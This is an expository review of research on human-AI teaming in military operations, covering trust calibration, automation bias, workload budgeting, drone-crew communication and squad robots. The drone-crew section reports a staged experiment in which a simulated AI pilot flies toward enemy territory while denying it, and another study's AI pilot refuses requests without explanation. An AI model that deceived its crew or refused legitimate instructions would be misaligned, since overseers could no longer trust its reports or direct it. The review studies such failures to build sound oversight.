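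Baker and colleagues also combined the answers afterwards, as if the participants had voted in groups of eight. When the AI was wrong, these simulated groups were right 74% of the time with fast advice and 100% with slow advice. A commander who adds reviewers to catch an agent's errors may therefore gain little if they all see its answer first. A simple precaution would be to have reviewers record their own views before they see the agent's answer.

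### How trust falls and recovers

An error can reduce trust more than a success raises it, and some of this imbalance is reasonable. Suppose an operator knows nothing about a new agent and estimates its reliability with a simple rule:

estimated reliability = (right recommendations + 1) / (all recommendations + 2)

After nine correct recommendations, the operator's estimate of the agent's reliability is 10/11, or 91%. One error lowers it to 10/12, or 83%, and the agent then needs ten more correct recommendations in a row to bring it back to 91%. An operator whose trust recovers slowly after an error may therefore be weighing the agent's record correctly.

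Her trust should also recover only for situations like those the agent has handled well. If it failed on flooded ground, ten good routes on dry roads are little evidence that it can now handle floods.

An accurate explanation of an error can limit the loss of trust, because an operator who learns that the agent used dry-weather data can still trust it in dry weather. In Chen and colleagues' experiment on language-model planners, however, explanations of what had gone wrong did not significantly raise trust. That was appropriate, since half of GPT-4o's plans were still wrong. The slight rise in trust after GPT-4o rewrote its plans is more worrying, because participants had no evidence that the new plans were better.

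An operator can't judge an agent's next recommendation from an apology alone. If an agent apologises for sending a truck into mud but keeps using the same data, any trust it regains is misplaced. Gall and Stanton describe an earlier experiment in which people initially trusted human-like agents less than a plain computer, but lost less trust in them after errors and regained it more easily. This is partly a concern for designers who want calibrated trust, because people may keep trusting a human-like agent more than its performance justifies.

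Researchers should therefore judge a trust repair by the decisions that follow it. If an apology or explanation leads operators to accept more wrong recommendations as well as more right ones, it may have restored their trust without helping them judge which recommendations to accept.

### Automation bias and expertise

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automation. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no alert appeared. Operator A's 12 wrong acceptances are errors of commission. Errors of omission don't appear in a log of accepted and rejected recommendations, because there was no recommendation to log.

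The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

In May 2025 the same researchers asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to identify a target. The cadets then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than that of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The public sample came from nine countries and had taken the test earlier, so nationality or growing familiarity with AI could explain some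 of the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none of them faced consequences for a mistake.

Experienced personnel may lean towards algorithm aversion. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to the abstract, which Schneier reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), there was strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced it. Whether that was an improvement depends on which recommendations were right. Refusing a strike that would kill many civilians may be correct whether a person or an AI recommended it, and in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, explanations made people accept more wrong answers.

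Participants in an experiment also know they are being studied, so they may take more care than they would on a long shift. Early reports about Lavender, an AI system that Israel used in Gaza, claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a target. Kahn and colleagues think those reports are probably wrong and attribute the system's use to the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If they are right, training operators to be more sceptical would not have addressed the main problem, because commanders had already decided how much error to tolerate.

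Knowledge of the task and experience with the tool may have different effects. An officer who understands the ground can spot a route that no truck could use. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more, and their trust in its results was slightly less well calibrated. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A skilled officer who has watched an agent succeed for months may therefore need more help to stay alert than she did in her first week.

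Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose deliberate "friction" that makes operators question advice before they follow it. Their case is philosophical, with no experiment. Friction also takes time, so it makes most sense for irreversible decisions.

### A calibration procedure

A unit should first state the agent's reliability separately for each situation. Suppose the agent that was right 80 times out of 100 was right 57 times out of 60 in dry weather (95%) and 23 times out of 40 after heavy rain (about 58%). The overall figure of 80% understates its reliability in dry weather and overstates it after rain.

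The unit then has to decide how reliable is reliable enough. If a wrong acceptance is *k* times as harmful as a wrong rejection, and *p* is the chance that a recommendation is right, an operator who can't check it should accept it only when

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If wrong acceptances are three times as harmful as wrong rejections, the threshold is 75%. The operator can accept the dry-weather recommendations and check only the 40 made after rain. If she rejects 14 of the 17 wrong ones and two of the 23 right ones, she makes 57 + 14 + 21 = 92 correct decisions. She makes half as many errors as A and B did, and checks fewer than half of the recommendations.

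Reliability figures for a rare situation call for caution because they are based on few cases. An agent that is wrong one time in ten has a 12% chance of getting 20 recommendations in a row right.

Next, users should see the agent fail before they depend on it. If an agent is right 97% of the time, more than half of users will see no failure in their first 20 recommendations. Trainers therefore have to stage some failures, including plausible but flawed plans like the currency exchange that so many people trusted. They should also tell users how often such failures really happen. Otherwise a soldier who sees five staged errors in an afternoon may conclude that the agent is useless.

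Once the agent is in use, the unit should separately count how often operators accept bad recommendations and how often they reject good ones, broken down by situation and operator. Wrong rejections are easy to miss because if a planner rejects a recommended road and sends the convoy another way, nobody finds out whether the first road was passable. Exercises with known answers can reveal these errors, and after operations the unit can have someone review a random sample of rejected recommendations.

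The unit should use these counts to choose a remedy. If an operator wrongly accepts recommendations mainly when she is busy, she needs fewer tasks or fewer recommendations, and instruction about trust won't help. If she keeps rejecting sound advice in one kind of situation, the unit can show her the agent's record there. After a major software update, the unit has to measure the agent's reliability again, because the operators' trust will still be based on the old version.

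## Keeping the operator's workload within limits

When an agent drives a vehicle, the operator supervises it, checks what it proposes and deals with its failures. Supervising is usually light work, but a failure can give the operator a lot to do at once.

An operator's average workload can fall while its peaks rise. Suppose an operator steering one robot vehicle by hand is busy for 45 minutes of every hour. An agent takes over the driving, and the unit gives her three vehicles to look after. Supervising now takes 15 minutes of the hour, checking takes 10, and recovering two stuck vehicles takes five minutes each. She is busy for only 35 minutes, but if both vehicles get stuck at the same moment, she has ten minutes of work to do in the next five. Researchers call automation "clumsy" when it saves work in quiet periods and adds it in busy ones.

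### How many vehicles one person can run

A common estimate needs only two figures:

vehicles per operator = 1 + (time a vehicle can be left alone / time each interaction takes)

If a vehicle can run for 60 seconds without attention and each interaction takes 15 seconds, the operator can deal with four others before the first needs her again, so she can control five vehicles. If lower reliability cuts the 60 seconds to 30, she can control three.

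Both answers are upper limits. With five vehicles, she works for all 75 seconds of every 75-second cycle and has no time for the radio. The formula also assumes that the vehicles need her one at a time. If all five need her at once, the last one waits a full minute. The formula also leaves out the situation awareness she loses when she switches between vehicles. If she needs five seconds to work out where a vehicle is and what it is doing, each interaction takes 20 seconds, and the answers fall from five vehicles to four and from three to two.

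An operator can run more vehicles if one instruction covers several of them. Aldridge, Errico and colleagues, in *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, tested this at West Point in a pilot study presented in May 2025. Their 22 participants were cadets, staff and faculty, some of them civilians. Each moved four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation, stopping at three lines to radio for permission to continue. In one version, participants placed a waypoint for each robot at each line, twelve in all. In the other, they placed one waypoint per line, and the robots kept formation themselves.

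Participants also answered spoken questions about the situation every 30 seconds. They got 92.8% right with the coordinated group and 87.6% with individual waypoints, a statistically significant difference. The wedge was perfect with the group because software maintained it, and scored an average of 9.45 out of 12 with individual waypoints. Neither completion time nor NASA-TLX workload differed significantly.

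Coordination may not fully explain the better awareness. The two versions used different software, and in the group version people placed all the waypoints before the robots set off. Collisions didn't stop the robots, so nobody had to recover from a failure.

Recovery mattered much more in OFFSET, a swarm programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) measured the workload of two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The commander on duty wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a mock town as a tabletop model, and gave orders such as "survey this building". Software could choose which vehicles carried them out. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared this to a quarterback choosing a play.

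For such a swarm, the formula applies to groups. If a 30-second order kept ten drones busy for three minutes, one commander could run 1 + 180/30 = 7 groups, or 70 drones. That works only while no group needs individual attention.

Adams and colleagues used software that estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. It counted a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 estimates reached that level, or about 3%. The share was 16.2% during 35 minutes on 16 November, when visitors watched and the team sent out as many vehicles as it could, though the average score in that period was still below the overload threshold, at 54.9.

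The peaks in workload came largely from handling exceptions. Vehicles blocked one another after launch, and the commander issued extra orders to free them and send out more vehicles. The workload score was highest while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocked, and whether returning vehicles had finished their tasks or been disabled by simulated enemies. The longest overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, after the visitors had left, as the commander worked out which vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

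Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes, but their results support that answer for a specialist with plenty of help. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and revived disabled drones. Some of the vehicles were virtual, and most of the real ones were drones. In IEEE Spectrum, Adams notes that drones often face fewer physical barriers than ground robots, and that in earlier research workload rose with the number of ground robots. So an infantry soldier with three ground robots and no support staff could be busier than a commander with 80 drones.

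### Measuring workload

NASA-TLX is easy to administer and often sensitive to large changes in a task. *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency in Crewed Autonomous Intelligence Surveillance* describes a 2024 simulator study by Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues in which 27 people searched an area of sea for enemy ships while an AI pilot flew their aircraft. Only one was a licensed pilot, and 22 had never flown. Easy missions had 10 slow ships, and hard ones had 20 faster ships and a more complicated search pattern.

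On the hard missions, participants' questionnaire ratings rose by 11.5 points out of 100 for effort, 9.9 for mental demand and 13.1 for frustration. The share who correctly answered a question about the situation fell from 79% to 61%. Unlike the questionnaire ratings, heart-rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats) showed no clear relationship with mission difficulty.

One questionnaire at the end of a mission can't show when a two-minute peak in workload occurred. It may also miss small differences in an easy task. At West Point, the average workload scores were only 14.2 with individual waypoints and 12.5 with the group, so there was little room for improvement.

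A secondary task measures how much attention the main task leaves spare. Researchers give people a small extra job, such as responding to a tone, and see whether they become slower or less accurate at it when the main job gets harder. The West Point questions partly served this purpose, though they also tested how well people understood the situation. A unit could measure spare attention in a similar way by timing an operator's answers to routine radio calls. But an artificial extra job adds to the operator's workload, and she may neglect the main job to do it.

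Physiological measures run continuously without interrupting the operator, but they are hard to interpret. At Fort Campbell, the commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 100-point scale. At 10:43 on 16 November, as the longest overload began, the sensor-based score was 60.6, but the commander's own rating was 39.0, the second lowest of the shift. Near the end of the shift, the sensor-based score had fallen to 45.0, while the commander's rating was at its highest, 53.0.

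The two scales aren't directly comparable, but they should rise and fall together. Tiredness may have pushed up the later ratings. Adams and colleagues think that stress and fatigue also raised the commander's heart and breathing rates, which the software wrongly counted as physical work. No eye tracker fitted the headset, so they estimated visual workload with a model, and the noise meter failed for much of the exercise. The 3% overload figure is therefore rough and could be too high or too low.

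As with trust, most units would learn more from quick ratings and a log than from sensors. Here, the log would record what the vehicles required of the operator. If the ratings, the log and delays in answering the radio all indicate a high workload in the same few minutes, the unit knows where to reduce it.

### Fixed, requested and automatic help

An agent's help can stay the same throughout a mission, come when the operator requests it, or start automatically. The trade-offs are much the same as for fixed and changing authority. The University of the Bundeswehr Munich calls automatic help "adaptive automation" and says it needs information about the current and future demands on a pilot.

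In work published from 2017 onwards, German researchers built an associate system of this kind for a helicopter crew that also directs drones. The software held a list of the crew's tasks, with scores for each task's demands on sight, hearing, thought, speech and the hands. It inferred what each pilot was doing from button presses, speech and eye movements. It could then compare this activity with the mission plan to identify neglected tasks and predict when too many tasks would coincide.

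The system left the crew alone for as long as possible. If a pilot overlooked a problem but could handle it, the system drew his attention to it. If the extra task would overload him, the system simplified the task, for example by offering a solution he could accept by pressing one button. It took over a task only when the pilot couldn't manage it and the risk was high.

In one simulated mission, a pilot was taking off with a heavy load as enemy troops approached. He hadn't yet done the checklist that switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The software detected that flying the takeoff and finding his position on the map were already overloading him, so it completed the checklist itself. The pilot rated this support six out of seven.

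Military helicopter crews reviewed 45 such interventions. They found 87% useful but clearly understood what kind of help the system was giving in only 78%. In about ten cases, a pilot had to deal with a change he didn't fully understand. The researchers suggest announcing changes in advance. The study included no comparison missions without the system, so the ratings show pilots valued it but not how much it reduced their workload.

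Even a useful message takes some of the operator's attention. *Enhancing Military Helicopter Pilot* (Maiwald and Schulte, 2013) describes an assistant that estimated the pilot's spare mental capacity and used the estimate to choose the form of its messages. Such a system might use speech for a pilot who is busy looking at something else.

Agbeyibor and colleagues' study allows a limited comparison of the three kinds of help. In the basic version, the AI pilot flew a standard search pattern, and participants could redirect it. In another, they could also request a better pattern and then accept or reject it. In a third, the software steered around the ships, changing course as little as possible to stay outside their weapons' range. Ratings of mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between versions. On hard missions, situation awareness was highest when participants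 could request a pattern, perhaps because they had to examine each suggestion. But each person answered only one awareness question per mission.

Participants praised the automatic steering, which showed its planned path on the map. They were most frustrated by a fourth version, in which the AI pilot sometimes refused their requests without explanation. People may easily accept automatic action when they can predict it. But the steering responded to ships, and a change triggered by the operator's own workload is harder for her to predict.

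*Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (Singh, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that responded to the operator's condition. Nineteen people had to simultaneously track a target, watch gauges, balance fuel tanks and answer radio instructions. An agent could take over one task at a time. Everyone had one session with an agent that followed fixed rules and stepped in when sensor readings suggested overload. In another session, about half used an agent that had learned from recordings of earlier participants, and the rest used a version that kept adjusting to its user's behaviour.

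People using the personally tuned agent reported the highest workload, with an average NASA-TLX score of 65.2, compared with 61.4 for the rule-based agent and 55.8 for the untuned learning agent. They answered the radio faster and made fewer radio errors than people using the other agents. But they missed 26.6% of gauge and warning-light failures, compared with 15.6% for the untuned agent, even though the tuned agent took over that task most often.

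Singh and colleagues suggest that live tuning made the agent less predictable. That is plausible, but they report no significance test for the NASA-TLX scores, and different people used the two learning agents, so the 9.4-point gap could be due to chance. They also tuned the agent to people's actions, not their stated preferences. During the sessions, people trusted the untuned agent more, but afterwards those with the tuned agent rated theirs more reliable. Users' approval is therefore a poor guide to whether tuning has made their work easier.

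Participants tended to agree that it was hard to tell what the AI would do next, with average ratings from 3.9 to 4.4 out of 5 across all three agents. This unpredictability adds to the operator's workload. If the software takes over a vehicle just as the operator reaches for its controls, she has to find out whether she or the software is in control. If it hands the vehicle back too soon, she gets a new task before she has finished the old one.

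Imperfect sensors would make such surprises common. For example, an operator might be overloaded in 30 of 1,000 readings. Sensors that detect 90% of overloaded moments but give a false alarm in 5% of the others would trigger help in 27 of those 30 readings and in about 49 of the other 970. Nearly two thirds of the changes would come when she didn't need them.

A single threshold would also cause problems. While the visitors watched at Fort Campbell, the commander's scores kept crossing the overload line, so software that stepped in at 60 and withdrew at 59 would have switched back and forth. It would be better for the software to wait for several high readings and a task-related reason, such as a neglected checklist, and to return control only when the operator accepts it. Fixed help suits predictable busy periods, such as a launch, and requested help suits planning, when the operator has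 time to ask. Automatic help is most useful when a delay would be dangerous, provided the software announces the change and stays within the authority the unit has given it.

### A workload budget for one operator

A unit can estimate an operator's workload before a mission by listing every job, including recovery. The example below covers one operator with three ground vehicles during a 20-minute approach to an objective. The vehicles move as a group, and she gives the group a new command every 75 seconds. The unit wants her to be busy for no more than 70% of the approach and no more than 80% of any two-minute period.

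| Work | Whole phase | Worst two minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the group | 16 × 15 s = 240 s | 2 × 15 s = 30 s |
| Radio calls | 8 × 15 s = 120 s | 2 × 15 s = 30 s |
| Checking proposed route changes | 4 × 30 s = 120 s | 1 × 30 s = 30 s |
| Recovering a stuck vehicle | 2 × 60 s = 120 s | 1 × 60 s = 60 s |
| Catching up on the others after a recovery | 2 × 30 s = 60 s | 1 × 30 s = 30 s |
| Total | 660 s of 1,200 s (55%) | 180 s of 120 s (150%) |

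Moving the vehicles as a group keeps her average workload down. If each vehicle needed its own command every 75 seconds, the first row would rise to 720 seconds and she would be busy for 95% of the phase. But even with group commands, she has three minutes of work to do in the busiest two minutes.

The unit could handle that peak with a fixed rule that whenever she starts a recovery, the other two vehicles halt under cover and another soldier takes over the radio. She then has no group commands to give, and the route check can wait. This cuts her work from 180 seconds to 90, or 75% of the two minutes. The drawback is that the unit must be able to tolerate a short halt at any point on the route.

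The unit should measure all these times in rehearsals with the soldiers who will do the work. If a recovery takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the operator has no spare time in the busiest two minutes, even with the rule, and the unit needs a second operator or fewer vehicles.

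## Coordinating and communicating with an artificial crew member

When the operator with three vehicles starts recovering a stuck one, another soldier is supposed to take over her radio. That works only if he knows the recovery has begun, but this is when she is busiest and most likely to forget to tell him.

A crew has to decide who needs each piece of information, when they need it, and who will notice if it doesn't arrive. One member can send it unasked, which researchers call pushing, or another can request it, which they call pulling. Pulling takes an extra message and a wait, and it works only if the person who needs the information knows to ask. A photographer on a drone crew knows she needs the aircraft's height, but she has no reason to ask whether ice has just stopped it climbing.

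### An artificial pilot in a drone crew

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, tested whether software could do one of the three jobs in a simulated drone crew. The navigator planned the route and told the pilot about each target, including any limits on speed and altitude. The pilot flew the aircraft and agreed on a suitable altitude and speed with the photographer. The photographer took the picture and told the others whether it was good. All three communicated only by text chat.

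Thirty crews flew five 40-minute missions each. The navigators and photographers were all students. Ten crews had another student as pilot, and ten had a researcher who knew the job well and followed a script for asking the others well-timed questions. In the remaining ten, the pilot was software that used ACT-R, a computer model of human thought and memory. The software had a vocabulary of 58,000 words but had trouble parsing the different ways people phrase things, so its crewmates got templates for their messages.

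| Average result | Software pilot | Student pilot | Researcher as pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score (out of 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score (out of 1,000) | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Target processing (out of 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates sent by the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, 5.8 | 14.2, 7.4 | 17.9, 12.7 |

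Mission scores did not differ significantly between the software and student crews, though ten crews of each kind are too few to show that they were equally good. The software crews scored significantly lower on target processing, by 46 points. This score falls by one point for every second the aircraft spends at a target and by 200 for a bad or missed photograph, so the gap is equivalent to 46 extra seconds per target, or one more failed photograph about every four targets.

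The comparison also overstates the software's performance. In four of its 50 missions, the software stopped interacting with its crewmates, which would have left a real crew without a pilot. The researchers replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates.

In 120 test runs with simple programs as crewmates, the software had averaged 889, well above the student pilots. Its score fell to 608 when it worked with people, so poor flying doesn't seem to have been the main problem.

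In Cooke and colleagues' counts, the software crews sent the fewest updates and also asked the fewest questions. Cooke and colleagues describe these crews as pulling information more than pushing it, but the counts suggest that their problem was a lack of improvement. The student crews' questions fell by about half over the five missions, probably because crewmates had learned what to send without being asked, while the software crews' questions hardly changed.

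The crews with a researcher as pilot asked for and gave the most information, so frequent questions are not a sign of a bad crew. Good questions at the right time may have taught the students what the pilot needed. But the researcher also flew better than the other pilots, so communication doesn't fully explain these crews' results.

People's beliefs about the pilot mattered too. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) describes an earlier experiment with 20 crews in which every pilot was a student. In half the crews, the researchers told the navigator and photographer that the pilot was software. Those crews liked their pilot more and reported less workload than the others, but they planned less and processed targets less efficiently. Some of the weakness of crews with a software pilot may therefore come from how people treat a machine,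 and better software alone would not remove it.

### When the pilot fails

*Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, by McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019), reports a follow-up study of 22 student crews over ten missions, split between two sessions a week or two apart. In this Wizard-of-Oz study, a trained experimenter played the pilot, using a restricted vocabulary like the earlier software's. The researchers staged three kinds of failure. Displays lost information, the pilot misunderstood messages or left a target too early, and near the end of the last mission a simulated cyber-attack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory while denying it.

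Crews overcame about 65% of the display failures and 64% of the pilot's errors. Only nine of the 22 crews caught the cyber-attack, although the researchers had pointed out the dangerous location to every navigator during training. The other 13 had the information they needed to stop the aircraft, but nobody compared its course with the warning and raised the alarm in time.

Trust in the pilot fell from 4.09 after the first session to 3.54 after the second, on a five-point scale. The paper is inconsistent about which end of the scale means agreement, so the finding that trust fell depends on the researchers' interpretation. McNeese and colleagues suggest that bad experiences in the first session carried over into the second. A simpler explanation is that people answered the second questionnaire just after the pilot had deceived them, which would make lower trust sensible.

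The researchers also found that the two humans in the worst-performing crews trusted the pilot and each other less. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether low trust harmed performance or poor performance lowered trust.

In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues tested 30 crews with an AI pilot that never volunteered information. The pilot was again played by a person following a script. Once failures began, trust between the two human crew members rose, while their trust in the pilot fell. Navigators sent the pilot more unrequested information than anyone else received. The pilot's silence may have reduced trust in it, but the experiment can't establish this because the pilot had volunteered nothing before the failures either, and some of the failures were its own.

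Of these four aircraft experiments, only the one in the table used a real software pilot. The other three show how people behave towards a pilot they believe is artificial.

### Shared goals and predictable behaviour

Crewmates also need to anticipate what the agent will do. Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Let's Think Together!* using NeoCITIES, a simulation in which three-member teams allocate scarce emergency resources under time pressure. Some teams were entirely human, and others had one or two AI teammates. The mixed teams developed a shared understanding in much the same way as the human teams, and communication sped this up. But people trusted AI teammates less than human ones and felt that mixed teams had less shared understanding.

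Messages about actions and explicitly stated goals were especially helpful to the mixed teams. One plausible reason is that people can often guess a human colleague's goal from what he does, but find an agent's goal harder to guess. An agent that sends a fire engine east may be answering a call or covering for a station whose crew is out. A teammate who guesses wrong may send a second engine to the same place. Adding "to cover the east station" to the message would prevent that.

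In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) studied what people need to know about an agent before they can predict what it will do. Sixty people from a university, most of them experienced video-game players, each flew a simulated reconnaissance aircraft alongside one flown by a rule-based software agent. They had four minutes per round to identify targets and the weapons that hostile targets carried. Participants could press buttons to let the agent choose its own priorities, to set its priorities themselves, or to send it to an exact point. Beforehand, 20 participants read a six-page description of the agent, 20 practiced with it for one round, and 20 did neither.

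In interviews, 23 people said that understanding how the agent chose its path and targets helped them anticipate its actions. Most found the two formulas behind its priorities too complicated to use during the game. People who had read about the agent or practised with it were quicker to give it the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which suited its tougher aircraft. But the three groups' average scores were almost identical (1,287, 1,295 and 1,275 points), so better coordination did not produce better results overall.

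Seven participants sent the agent so many exact destinations that they neglected their own aircraft. They often became overwhelmed, and some failed the round. A predictable agent should need fewer commands, but Bowers and colleagues did not establish why these seven kept intervening. Some people may want close control even if they understand the software well.

### Teammates that can converse

The software pilot of 2016 needed templates because it could fail to understand a misspelling or an odd abbreviation. Modern language models can handle both, but understanding a message doesn't mean knowing what a crewmate will need next. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws heavily on aviation research, still attributes the weaker awareness of mixed teams to agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially during unexpected events.

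Researchers have begun to test language models that contribute to discussions without being asked. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) distinguishes reactive agents, which answer requests, from proactive ones, which detect that a discussion lacks information and retrieve it. It also reports that few studies have tested conversational agents with groups of people.

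*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) reports a promising result for groups whose members each held different facts. Groups with a language model as facilitator shared an average of 2.9 more facts than groups with no facilitator, a moderate to large effect. Human facilitators made no significant difference. The model got other people to share what they knew, much as the researcher who played the pilot did in 2016.

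People who work together soon develop shorthand, such as "the mill" for "the bridge beside the old mill". In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people often proposed shorthand that their language-model partners did not adopt. A crew gains less speed from practice if its agent keeps using the long version.

In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), pairs of people wrote software with an AI. Participants valued its unrequested suggestions but generally disliked its spoken output, and often turned the speech off early in the session. One complained that the AI kept talking once it started. On a crew radio, a long message could also block an urgent one.

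These experiments show that language models can offer information unasked and draw it out of others, but not that they have overcome the earlier agents' weakness in anticipating needs. Unlike the artificial pilot, none of the models had to work out what a busy crewmate would need several minutes later and send it in time.

### One report, late and on time

Suppose a drone will be close enough to photograph a bridge from minute 5 to minute 6. At minute 0 the navigator sends the target, and the photographer sets her camera for a height of 3,000 feet. At minute 1 the software pilot detects ice and can't climb above 2,500 feet. The photographer needs 90 seconds to reset the camera. A second target is four minutes beyond the bridge, in airspace that closes to the drone at minute 11.

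| Time | Pilot reports the ice at once | Pilot waits for a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | Photographer starts resetting the camera | Only the pilot knows about the ice |
| 2:30 | Camera is ready | Camera is still set for 3,000 feet |
| 4:45 | Drone approaches the bridge | Photographer notices the wrong height and asks why |
| 5:00 | Photographer takes the picture | Pilot answers; photographer starts resetting the camera |
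| 6:00 | Drone is on its way to the second target | Drone passes out of range of the bridge |
| 6:30 | Drone is on its way to the second target | Camera is ready; drone turns back |
| 8:00 | Drone is on its way to the second target | Photographer takes the picture |
| 9:00 | Drone reaches the second target | Drone is three minutes away |
| 11:00 | Crew has moved on | Airspace closes; navigator has to plan a new route |

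The pilot answers the photographer's question within 15 seconds, so it would score very well on response time. But the information reaches her four minutes late. The first photograph is three minutes late, the navigator has to replan, and whoever needs the second photograph has to wait for another flight.

The pilot can work out when the report becomes urgent:

latest report without delay = time of the crewmate's action − time she needs to prepare

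Here that is 5:00 − 1:30 = 3:30. A report at 4:30 would still have let the photographer take the picture at 6:00, one minute late. Waiting another half minute forces the drone to turn back, and the crew loses the second target.

Cooke and colleagues use a ratio to describe this kind of timing. If *I* is when the navigator sends the target information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer settle the flight details, and *F* is when the photographer reports a good picture, then

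coordination score = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

If she reports each picture immediately, the score is 1.25 (5/4) with the timely report and about 2.7 (8/3) with the late one. A navigator who sent the target information ten minutes earlier would also raise the score, so a high score isn't always bad. The researchers therefore examined how the score varied from target to target. To know whether reports arrive in time, a unit should also record how often they miss the recipient's deadline.

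### Communication rules for an agent

An agent should report, without being asked, any change that affects what a crewmate is about to do, early enough for the crewmate to adapt. Its designers have to give it a list of each person's upcoming tasks, the information each task depends on, and how long each takes to prepare for. With that list, the software pilot could have checked whether the ice warning affected the photographer's next task. When the agent changes its own plan, it should also announce the change and the goal it serves.

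Every message interrupts someone, so the agent should send one only when it is expected to save more time than it takes to read. For example, if a report takes two crewmates ten seconds each to read and could prevent a three-minute delay, it is worth sending when the chance of preventing the delay is above 20/180, or about 11%. The agent should not repeat an update when nothing has changed. It should hold routine messages while a crewmate is doing something that needs her full attention, but it should still send a warning that would change what she is doing.

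The agent should confirm an instruction by repeating the action and what it applies to, as in "Climbing to 2,500 feet for the bridge", because "Received" does not show that it has understood. In an example from the instructions for the 2016 experiment, the navigator describes the next waypoint in two messages, and between them the photographer asks for more height at the current one. The pilot may then apply the extra height to the wrong waypoint. Putting all the details in one message and naming the waypoint each time would prevent this. If an instruction is still unclear, the agent should ask about the unclear part. If a crewmate uses new shorthand, the agent should check the meaning once and then use the shorthand too.

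**How to announce a failure.** The agent should state what has stopped working, what it is doing now, and what it needs, from whom and by when. For example, it might say, "I have lost my altitude reading and am holding level. Photographer, send me the altitude within 30 seconds." An agent that has crashed can't send this message, so separate software should alert the crew when the agent's regular signal stops. An agent under an enemy's control may send false reports, so the crew also needs a source of the aircraft's position independent of the agent, and one person assigned to compare that position with the route.

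The crew should also agree on who will ask for an important report if it doesn't arrive. In the example, the photographer could check the height at 3:15 on every approach, which leaves 15 seconds for an answer before her deadline.

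## Adding an autonomous robot to an infantry squad

The drone crews in those experiments could keep their eyes on a screen, but a soldier in an infantry squad has to watch the area his squad leader assigned him while walking over rough ground with a weapon and a heavy pack. The others look elsewhere and rely on him to see anyone who appears in his area. They also rely on him to cover them with fire when they move and to drag them to safety if they are wounded.

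*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes how a robot might help on an imagined patrol. A small display on a soldier's body armour flashes and shows that mortars have recently hit the path ahead and that a rock ledge shelters another path. He waves the squad onto the sheltered path. But while he reads the display, nobody is watching his part of the ground.

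The length of each look matters as well as the total time he spends looking. If *g* is the length of each look, *w* is how long a person is in view, and *T* is the time from the start of one look to the start of the next, then for looks longer than *w*

chance of missing the person entirely = (*g* − *w*) / *T*

Suppose an enemy soldier takes two seconds to cross a gap between two walls. A squad member who reads a display for five seconds out of every 30 will miss the crossing completely if it starts in the first three seconds of reading, which is a 3/30, or 10%, chance. If he instead glances at the display for one second out of every six, he spends the same share of his time on it but will always be looking up for at least part of the crossing. This calculation favors short glances because it ignores the time eyes need to readjust to distant ground. Still, it is a good reason to design a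 squad robot's display for glances instead of reading.

### What a robot can do for a squad, and what it costs

General James Rainey, who led the US Army's modernisation command, wanted machines to meet the enemy first. "We should never again trade blood for first contact," he told soldiers in 2023 (Judson, 2023, *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans*). His deputy, Lieutenant General Ross Coffman, compared robots to working dogs, which a handler brings to where they can do a job only they can do. The comparison is apt because robots, like dogs, need a handler's time and care.

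The table lists five jobs an infantry squad might give a robot and the burden each would add.

| Job | What the squad gains | What it costs the squad |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying equipment | Soldiers walk with lighter packs | The squad has to keep to ground the robot can cross |
| Scouting ahead | The enemy may fire at the robot first | One soldier watches its camera, and another guards him |
| Searching a building | Soldiers know more about a room before they enter | The robot warns anyone inside and may block a door or stairs |
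| Relaying radio messages | Soldiers and other robots can work further apart | Someone has to place the relay, change its battery and fetch it |
| Clearing a route of bombs | A bomb may destroy a machine instead of killing a soldier | The squad moves at the robot's pace and has to guard it while it works |

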